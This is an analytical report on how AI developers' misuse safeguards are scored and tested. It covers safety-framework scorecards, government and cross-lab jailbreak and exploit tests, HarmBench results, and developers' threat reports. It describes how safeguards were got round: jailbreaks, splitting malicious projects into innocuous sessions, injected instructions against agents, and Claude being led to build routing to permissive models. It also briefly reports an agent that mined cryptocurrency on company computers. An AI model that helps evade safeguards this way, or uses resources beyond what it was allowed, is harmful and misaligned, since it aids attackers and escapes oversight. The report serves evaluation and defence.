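| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% | 22% | 21% |
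| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The median is 18%, so a typical framework falls between a bare mention and partial coverage. Anthropic's score of 34% describes its policy rather than the safety of its models. The policy contains about a third of what the authors would expect from a mature industry, a standard they acknowledge is aspirational for such a young one.

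Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best text that any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion. This is the most useful number in the study because it is evidence against the objection that the standard is impossible to meet. At least one of the twelve has already made each promise in that hypothetical framework.

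The largest gap is in governance, where a company that copied the best text would score 75% but the median score is 20%. Most companies scored zero for having a senior executive whose job is to manage these risks, while Anthropic scored 75%. All twelve companies scored 10% or less for having a process to discover new kinds of danger, and less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

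The "treating" column is the most relevant to misuse safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI score well above the other developers in it, and xAI scores lowest, at 5%. xAI ties with Anthropic and Google under "analysing", where it probably got credit for its numerical limit on answers to restricted questions.

Small differences in the overall score mean little. If all 65 criteria had the same weight, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 percentage points to a company's total. Three such changes could put OpenAI level with Anthropic or just ahead. Meta's lead over Google also depends on the weights. If "treating" counted double, Google would have about 22% and Meta 21%. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might score a passage differently, and they published their quotations and reasoning for every score so readers can check them.

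They also explain why another scorecard, Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch counted research and model cards, while SaferAI counted only the commitments in a company's framework. Meta's framework set out concrete catastrophe scenarios, while Google's relied more on wording that gave the company discretion.

### Which frameworks have changed

SaferAI scored the frameworks of 2025. It assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pledge to pause. Later versions drop the pledge but add Risk Reports and a yearly outside review, so Anthropic's score could now be higher or lower.

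Google revised its framework in April 2026. Meta replaced its own the same month with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which the Future of Life Institute describes in its evidence for the index. The new policy requires a Chief AI Officer to approve each deployment, and Meta promises a report on risks and safeguards with every major release. Meta's governance score of 15% is therefore probably too low for its current framework. xAI has at least renamed its framework, and as of August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 version. The other seven companies may have made changes too. SaferAI's public ratings, updated in July 2026, are a better guide to current policies than the table above.

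SaferAI also left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework because it considered the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive. Readers who want to know what Anthropic now promises about hacking would need a score for the compliance framework too.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts then received the evidence and graded the domains they knew best. They did not grade individual indicators, and the institute did not set weights for them, so an expert could treat one indicator as decisive and ignore another. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

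| Company | Overall | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | No |
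| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades, which appear to be rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI needed another 0.05 to avoid an F. OpenAI's score is so close to the boundary between two grades that the institute lists it as a C in its table and a C+ in the accompanying text.

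The three domains missing from the table cover company governance, information sharing, and plans for controlling far more capable AI. Leaving them out to focus on misuse doesn't change the order of the companies, except that Z.ai and Alibaba tie.

The reviewers' comments on risk assessment explain why even the leaders got only a C+. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, and almost none had let outsiders audit its evaluations. Developers had often paid the outside testers who examined their models. OpenAI told the institute that payment never depends on the result, but it also said that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after OpenAI's staff had used the model widely.

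Meta's D+ for risk assessment reflects more disclosure than before, though the reviewers placed it well below the three leaders. The company published results on both dangerous capabilities and safeguards. According to the institute's evidence, Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards met its "high" threshold for chemical and biological risk, and judged that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Outside companies tested the model's resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks.

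The index also graded models that their developers have since replaced. It assessed Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI on GPT-5.5 and Google on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it predates Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon. Its evidence on xAI's risk assessment was already out of date when the index closed, because it came from the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1 and xAI had published its card for Grok 4.20 in April.

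### Why Meta scored below Z.ai and Alibaba

Meta has a safety framework but received a D- for current harms, below the C- given to both Z.ai and Alibaba, which have not published one. This is possible because the domain covers nine things other than promises: four collections of benchmarks, protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarks on AI content, privacy, safety incidents and military use. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can only infer which of the nine lowered Meta's grade.

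The benchmarks are a likely cause. The grading sheet lists the scores for Meta's Muse Spark as "Not available" on all four benchmark collections. Alibaba's model had the best average on one collection, and Z.ai's had the best on another. The institute doesn't explain why Meta's scores are missing or tell reviewers how to treat the gaps.

Meta also had a worse record of incidents. Court filings that became public in January 2026 alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use chatbots for romantic and sexual conversations. Meta called this account selective. A New Mexico jury later found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Z.ai's entry was much milder. A Chinese agency had named its chatbot for collecting more personal data than users had authorised. Alibaba's entry concerned an experimental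 agent that used company computers to mine cryptocurrency, and reviewers thought Alibaba had handled it properly.

Other indicators should have favoured Meta, at least over Z.ai, because Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private while Z.ai released the full weights of its flagship model without protection against fine-tuning. But open weights can also earn credit in the same domain, because the privacy indicator favours models that people can run on their own computers. The watermarking evidence for Z.ai and Alibaba is a Chinese standard that requires companies to label AI content.

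Reviewers may also have mistakenly given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's preparations. Alibaba never returned the survey, but the grading sheet lists answers under its name that describe emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours. The appendix lists the same answers under Z.ai, so the institute seems to have put them in the wrong row of the grading sheet.

Meta's D- may still be reasonable as a grade for harm to the public, but it doesn't show that Meta guards less well than Z.ai against someone who wants to build a weapon. The grade partly reflects harm to children, which has little to do with weapons, and without the missing benchmarks we can't tell which company guards better.

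### Safety or disclosure

SaferAI's study deliberately measures what companies disclose. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company would score badly if it didn't publish its excellent safeguards, and would score well for fine promises even if it ignored them. They also warn that their criteria cover whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company can therefore earn credit for defining a capability threshold that is far too high to identify a dangerous model.

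They use xAI as an example of how a developer can drop a commitment before having to act on it. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattack, and the final version, which xAI published in August 2025, no longer contained the thresholds. A score for the final text records that they are missing, but not that Grok 4 exceeded some of them.

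The index was meant to measure companies' behaviour more directly, and its current-harms domain partly does. Its other two grades on misuse still depend heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to distinguish "between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation" when companies control the evidence. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it left out the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

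The risk assessment grades don't distinguish a missing safeguard from missing information. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before release, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had published nothing on the subject. All four received an F. Z.ai's answer is evidence that a safeguard was missing, but the other three companies may have run such tests privately. The grading scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". The first half describes what reviewers could see, but a lack of published information can't establish that serious harm is uncontrolled.

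Disclosure can raise a developer's grade even without a framework, and a developer may get no credit for a safety team it hasn't disclosed. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Reviewers cited Z.ai's and Alibaba's dedicated safety teams as one reason for the D-. Z.ai had told the institute that its team had more than ten technical staff working on areas such as jailbreaks and classifiers.

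Openness can also count against a company. Anthropic's list of incidents includes a hacking campaign that misused its model, which the public knows about because Anthropic detected and reported it. A developer that never looked for such misuse would have fewer incidents listed. Reviewers can allow for this, but readers can't see whether they did because the institute doesn't publish its scoring weights.

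Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, avoids some of this confusion by presenting its scores as measures of transparency. A low grade means that readers know little about a company, but if it appeared on a "safety" index, they might conclude that the company's models are dangerous.

### The missing surveys

Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. This can lower their marks, both because reviewers have less evidence about their practices and because answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

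xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition. It also fell from a D in the previous edition to an F, and from fourth place to seventh. The missing survey may have contributed, but so may two indicators that the institute added to current harms this year, on incidents and military use. The new incident record included Grok's mass production of sexualised images of real people, some of them children, which reviewers criticised severely. Part of xAI's fall could therefore reflect worse conduct, part a change in what the index counts, and part silence. The published grades don't allow anyone to separate them.

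### The graders' own interests

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology and openly uses the index for that purpose. In its short summary of the results, it says the index should create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Some indicators reward agreement with particular policies. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reject that call and still have excellent safeguards against misuse.

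The superintelligence statement probably has little effect on the grades. If all the indicators within a domain counted equally, it could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points, though combined with the rounding, that could still change a letter grade. The statement belongs to information sharing, so it shouldn't affect the three grades that matter most for misuse.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Most are academics, but some also run campaigning organisations. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer publicly disputed OpenAI's defence of its framework under California law. David Krueger, who founded the organisation Evitable, called companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results. Reviewers with such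 views might grade the whole industry harshly. They have less obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Mistral, so the ranking deserves more trust than the absolute grades.

SaferAI has an interest in the results of its study because it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third, ahead of Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role. G42 may have scored well because it followed good advice, but a high score from the organisation that gave the advice is weak evidence that the advice was right.

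The two scorecards also share material. SaferAI supplied the institute with indicators and evidence for the frameworks domain, though the institute's reviewers decided the grades. Both scorecards rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest for their frameworks, but this agreement is weaker evidence than if the two investigations had been separate.

### Should silence count as failure?

Imagine a domain with nine indicators in which a company averages 1.5 on five of them, and nobody has any information about the other four. Its grade depends on what the graders do with the gaps:

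| Treatment of the four gaps | Average | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Count each as zero | 0.83 | D- |
| Leave them out | 1.50 | D+ |
| Assume an A on each | 2.61 | C+ |

The evidence is the same in all three rows. A single letter grade doesn't show which choice was made, and readers of the index face much the same problem with Meta's blank benchmarks.

The best argument for counting undisclosed results as zero is that it discourages companies from hiding poor ones. Suppose another company knows that it would score 3.0 on five indicators and 0.5 on the other four. If it discloses everything, it averages 1.89, or a C-. If it hides the four bad results, it averages 3.0, or a B, when graders leave gaps out, but only 1.67, or a D+, when they count gaps as zero.

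Stelling and colleagues also argue that they chose criteria companies ought to document publicly, because a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to its word, and outsiders can't do that if the promise is unpublished. On this view, zero is an accurate score for a missing commitment, whatever the company does internally.

The study scores only companies that published a framework. This favors companies that publish nothing, because they avoid the low score a thin framework would receive. The study lists six more companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, that had promised a framework but not published one. Counting those six as zeros would lower the median score from 18% to about 14%.

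The argument for scoring missing information as zero is much weaker when the score is meant to describe how a model behaves. A company may have given the details to a regulator in confidence, as Mistral may have done in Europe. A small developer may lack the staff to document what it does. SaferAI stopped scoring research papers and system cards after its first round of ratings in 2024, partly because doing so could favour large companies that publish a lot. Outside researchers run the benchmarks for which Meta's model had no scores, so the blank cells don't show that Meta withheld anything.

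Graders could handle most of this by grading disclosure and safeguards separately. A missing framework, system card or survey answer would score zero on disclosure, because only the company could have supplied it. On safeguards, graders would mark the answer as unknown and show the range of grades the company might get if it were known. DeepSeek would still get an F for publishing no framework, but the F would no longer imply that reviewers had examined its safeguards and found none.

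## Common tests run on models from many developers

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in the scorecards by testing the models themselves. In a common test, one organisation gives every model the same prompts and grades the answers by the same rules, so a developer can't improve its result by choosing easier prompts or a more lenient grader. Even a developer that publishes nothing gets a score, as long as the testers can access its model.

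Common tests were rare until recently. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), from a university centre that studies large AI models, cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used in evaluations of state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Governments had started testing models too, but the British institute now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported results for five models without naming them, which did not help outsiders compare them.

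### DeepSeek against OpenAI and Anthropic

UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports similar results with a wider set of public jailbreaks, at 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models.

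The gap is too large to come from chance or a slightly stricter grader. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the test left out the risk-control system that DeepSeek uses on its own service, which made R1 safer in the company's tests. The 94% is still the right figure for judging misuse, because anyone planning harm can download the model, but it is weak evidence of how carefully DeepSeek guards its own app. The best American model also solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, so an attacker would have gained less from DeepSeek's answers.

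The American models in this comparison came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more about their safeguards than almost any other developer. CAISI did not include Google, Meta or xAI, so the result can't show whether American developers in general do better than DeepSeek. NIST's summary also doesn't give a separate figure for gpt-oss, which would have been useful because gpt-oss, like DeepSeek's models, is open-weight.

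The government had a political interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's choices of which models to test and what to measure therefore deserve a close look. For example, in its next report on a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how often the model repeated Chinese government talking points in four languages, but it published no rate for malicious requests, so readers learned nothing about the model's misuse safeguards.

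On the other hand, CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers, most clearly in its 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.2 refuses some requests but not others

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, compares the model's safeguards with those of GPT-5.5, several versions of Claude Opus, and two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. CAISI tested the American models in their public versions, with classifiers on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding safeguards. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2.

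CAISI ran three tests of misuse:

- It sent 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way.
- It gave the models ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which they try to turn a known browser flaw into an attack, and counted how many messages passed before a refusal or a block. GLM-5.2 never refused.
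- It asked sensitive biology questions from a private set. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models, and in more detail.

The first two results suggest that GLM-5.2 reacts to stated intentions more than to the work itself. Most attackers can leave out their intentions. A benchmark of only openly malicious requests would have rated the model as well protected against hacking and missed the larger weakness.

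A model that works on ExploitBench tasks isn't necessarily misbehaving, because defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. CAISI's report has no over-refusal test, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the American models' safeguards blocked while achieving their better results.

Thirty requests is also a small sample. One more answer changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points. Even a model that refused all 30 might comply fairly often, since a model that complied with 9.5% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result:

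(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 5%

A test of this size is large enough to clearly show a gap like DeepSeek's in 2025, but too small for a difference of a few points to be meaningful.

CAISI also checked how much relevant detail each answer contained. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers to hacking requests, so an attacker who got past a refusal often got a less useful answer. The biology test measured whether the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer therefore counts against the model as much as a correct one, although it would help an attacker much less.

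Chinese developers also differ from one another. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attacks of this kind that CAISI tried, but an automated attacker that kept adapting succeeded sooner against it than against the American models. These attacks turn a model against its user, which is a different problem from misuse by the user, but preventing either depends on how well the developer trained the model to resist manipulation.

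### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two weeks after CAISI finished evaluating GLM-5.2, it and UK AISI published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of Moonshot's new model. The study found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, but that it was less capable than the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

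The institutes tested the American models with their classifiers and other outer safeguards off, so these figures compare the models' abilities rather than what an outside user could get from them. An outside user gets all of Kimi K3's ability, but much less from a model such as Claude Fable 5.1, whose classifiers pass hacking requests to a weaker model, unless they find a way around the classifiers. A less capable model without effective safeguards can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a more capable one with them. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though the network was small, weakly defended and unguarded.

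Open-weight models improved quickly after the Kimi K3 study. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 three weeks later, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own ExploitBench comparison. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Baptista and Chen reported that these included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. They also reported that critics expected such protections to be harder to enforce after people downloaded the model.

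*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, chose the attacks and knows what its own classifiers catch, so the perfect result for Claude deserves less weight than the poor one for GLM-5.3. Z.ai had a commercial motive too, since it presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. CAISI has no model to sell, and its finding that GLM-5.2 never refused exploit work supports Anthropic's general point. But Anthropic's description of the release as "without meaningful safeguards" is harsh, since Z.ai delayed releasing the weights to work on safeguards.

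### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models to run the tests. The exercise therefore mainly measured behavior the models had learned in training and provides little evidence about the finished products.

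The results did not always favour the company running the test. OpenAI (2025) found Claude less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A company's comparison is more believable when it favours a rival's model.

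GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both did badly, though OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4o and not for GPT-4.1. VentureBeat noted that the models that did better all reasoned before answering. But in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off.

The comparison was not entirely fair, even though the models received the same prompts. To test whether users could persuade a model to ignore its operator's instructions, OpenAI replayed, word for word, prompts that its red-teamers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did very well, but OpenAI said this was to be expected given how the prompts were found. Claude might have other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Mistakes by OpenAI's automated grader also affected the results. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the two were about equal after OpenAI accounted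 for these mistakes. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions and said it was not attempting an exact comparison.

### HELM Safety and AIR-Bench

Stanford's HELM Safety combines five public benchmarks and covers more developers than either the government studies or the cross-test. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain harmful requests, and a third test uses attacks that Anthropic collected from red-teamers. XSTest mixes dangerous prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, to detect over-refusal. The fifth, BBQ, measures social bias rather than misuse. The Future of Life Institute took these scores, which have a maximum of 1, from the HELM Safety site in November 2025.

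| Developer | Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The six developers look fairly close in the overall column because four of the five tests hardly distinguish between them. SimpleSafetyTests, for example, has only 100 blunt requests, and Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* marks the test as saturated. Nearly all of the difference comes from HarmBench, where the gap between OpenAI and xAI is 58 points, compared with 14 points overall. For comparing misuse safeguards, HELM Safety's HarmBench score is therefore more useful than its overall score.

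HarmBench has limits too. Its 400 requests range from misinformation to chemical and biological harm, so a low score doesn't show which dangers a model handles badly. The original version wraps its requests in 16 kinds of attack, but HELM puts each request to the model directly, as Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* explains. HELM's scores therefore cover plain requests, not jailbreaks. The prompts are also public, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or through web data, and its model may then refuse these 400 requests but not similar ones. CAISI avoids this by keeping its misuse prompts private, but then outsiders can't check whether the prompts are fair.

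Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's own test, but it had the worst HarmBench score of the six models tested. Both results may be accurate, since xAI's framework concentrates on a narrow set of biological and chemical questions and HarmBench covers much more. Still, readers who saw only xAI's figures would have thought Grok 4 was among the safest models.

HELM had not evaluated Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Anyone could download GLM-4.6 and test it, so secrecy can't explain its absence. Common tests can cover developers that publish nothing, but only if someone pays to run them.

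AIR-Bench 2024, another shared test on Stanford's platform, is broader still. It has 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies, an average of about 18 prompts per category. That makes it a good guide to what companies say they forbid. Weapons and hacking make up only a small part of the overall score, so a reader interested in them would need the scores for the relevant categories, but 18 prompts are too few to separate two similar models.

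### Do developers that publish do better?

OpenAI and Anthropic published the most detailed system cards in 2025, and their models did much better in these tests than those of DeepSeek, which published no card. The gap was 86 percentage points in CAISI's jailbreak test. On HarmBench, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.95, and the other four developers averaged about 0.55.

Among the other four developers, those that had published more did not consistently score better. xAI had published a framework and, belatedly, a card for Grok 4, but it scored below DeepSeek. Google and Meta scored almost the same, even though Google had published more about dangerous capabilities by then. Having a card therefore predicted little. The companies that published detailed tests of their safeguards had strong refusals, but there were only two of them, with one model each on HarmBench. R1 was also first released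 seven months before GPT-5, so part of DeepSeek's gap may come from comparing an older model with newer ones.

GLM-5.2 is another partial exception. Z.ai had no public framework in June 2026 and reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, yet the model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests. Its results on biology and exploit work are closer to the usual pattern.

Even where the pattern holds, publishing a system card probably doesn't itself make a model safer. A company that spends heavily on safeguards has better results and more to write about, while a company with embarrassing results has a reason not to publish them. A missing card is a reason to test a model, but it doesn't show how the model would perform.

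### When the safeguards block the testers

Classifiers make it harder for independent testers to measure a model's ability. When Vals AI and Agents' Last Exam tested Claude Fable 5, it refused many of their tasks or passed them to a weaker model.

Suppose a model could complete 80% of a set of tasks, but its safeguards block 35% of them, and the blocked tasks are as hard as the rest. The tester can then report three quite different scores:

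| Treatment of blocked tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 0.65 × 80% = 52% |
| Leave them out | 80% |
| Let a weaker model do them, with 50% success | 52% + 0.35 × 50% = 69.5% |

The first score measures what a user gets if nothing replaces the blocked answers, the second measures what the model can do, and the third measures what a user gets from the two models together. A ranking that mixes these scores could place a very capable, heavily guarded model below a mediocre one with no safeguards, and readers might conclude that the guarded model is less dangerous because it is less capable.

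CAISI largely avoids the problem because OpenAI and Anthropic give it versions of their models with the classifiers off. It measures ability on those versions and safeguards on the public ones. Its ExploitBench safeguard test measures the point at which a model gets blocked. Both versions keep their refusal training, so CAISI may still underestimate the models' ability. Most independent testers don't have this access, which they depend on the developer to grant. Strong safeguards can therefore make a model's dangerous abilities hard for outsiders to measure, even if the developer doesn't intend to hide them.

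Safeguards on a company's own service can also change between tests. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks in August, so identical prompts could have produced very different results in July and September. Testers need to record the date and which safeguards were on, and repeat the test after a change like this.

### What a refusal rate means for an open-weight model

Open-weight models are easier to test because outsiders can run the exact version they want, repeat the test years later and study the model's internals, all without permission. UK AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to the weights. In these respects, a developer such as DeepSeek that releases weights but writes little about them can be easier to check than one that publishes a long system card about a closed model.

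A refusal rate means less for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore says that its prompt-only tests give a lower bound on how easily people can misuse such a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same weakness as GLM-5.2, regardless of how much OpenAI publishes.

Refusals in open-weight models still deter casual users, and they protect businesses that build products on the model and don't want it to help their customers commit crimes. For a determined attacker, though, the model's ability matters more. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. If that interval is typical, anyone willing to wait a few months can get similar hacking ability without Claude's safeguards.

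Defenders get those skills as well. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Small security teams that can't get into a vetted-access programme may have no better option. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, though they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do. Refusal tests don't measure which effect is larger. Testers would get a better estimate by giving the same tasks to a copy of the model with its refusals removed and to the best tools attackers and defenders already have. CAISI's study of GLM-5.2 did not include such a copy.

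## What reports of real misuse show

Testers write their own prompts, so even a good shared test can only approximate what criminals and hostile governments ask for. Better evidence comes from threat reports, in which a developer describes people it caught misusing its models and how it responded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish these reports regularly.

### What the reports count

| Developer | Reports since January 2025 | What it counts or describes | Main evidence |
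|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February, June and October 2025; February, June, August and October 2026 | Networks of accounts | Activity on its own accounts, then searches of the public web |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; September 2026 | Operations, or single accounts | Activity on its own accounts, tips from partners, public sources |
| Google | January and November 2025; February, May, September and November 2026 | Attackers and techniques, including those using other companies' AI | Gemini accounts, investigations of break-ins, research |

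OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone in the year to March 2026. The counts of networks and accounts aren't directly comparable, because one offender can have many accounts. An Iranian malware developer, for example, used free Claude accounts across 16 organisations, each with a single member.

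Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), last updated on 16 November, covers Gemini and other companies' tools. Google also draws on the work of Mandiant, its security business, which investigates break-ins for clients, so a case in Google's reports is not necessarily one that Gemini's safeguards missed. In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time found an attacker with an exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The exploit targeted a previously unknown flaw, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented a large attack. When Google finds people abusing Gemini, it disables their accounts.

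The number of cases in a report also depends on editorial choices. OpenAI's June 2025 report had ten cases, while its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, had two. By then, OpenAI had started publishing short reports on one or two campaigns at a time, so the drop isn't evidence that misuse fell.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so readers can't tell how many ordinary cases there were or how long a typical offender was active before Anthropic banned them. The report also includes "illicit distillation", in which rival developers secretly train their models on Claude's answers. This is partly a commercial complaint, and counting it with malware and fraud would inflate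 any total of misuse cases.

Microsoft and Meta also publish threat reports, but these mainly cover hacking and fake social media accounts, not misuse of their own AI models. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have no well-known equivalent.

### What the safeguards caught and missed

The Iranian developer wanted to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it refused less reliably when the developer split the project into small web development tasks and spread them over later sessions. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, Claude had helped build a program that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and stole browser passwords. Refusal training thus worked when the developer's intentions were stated, but the account monitoring that should have connected the tasks did so late.

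Monitoring was also late in a more dangerous case. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid the software's purpose and divided the work between sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, it asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but before Anthropic banned the group, it had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

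Anthropic's biology classifiers did better at blocking, though the people they blocked found other ways to get help. In May 2026, the classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve covert access to AI models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and warned other AI companies and governments, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator described the task as reducing over-refusal. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

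Another researcher planned bird flu experiments with Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two of its weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. Two projects on toxins were largely unhindered because the classifiers are designed to target known weapons that a novice might make. Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of intending harm. It concludes that classifiers can't reliably tell good purposes from bad in such work, and that only vetted users should have access to the strongest biological abilities.

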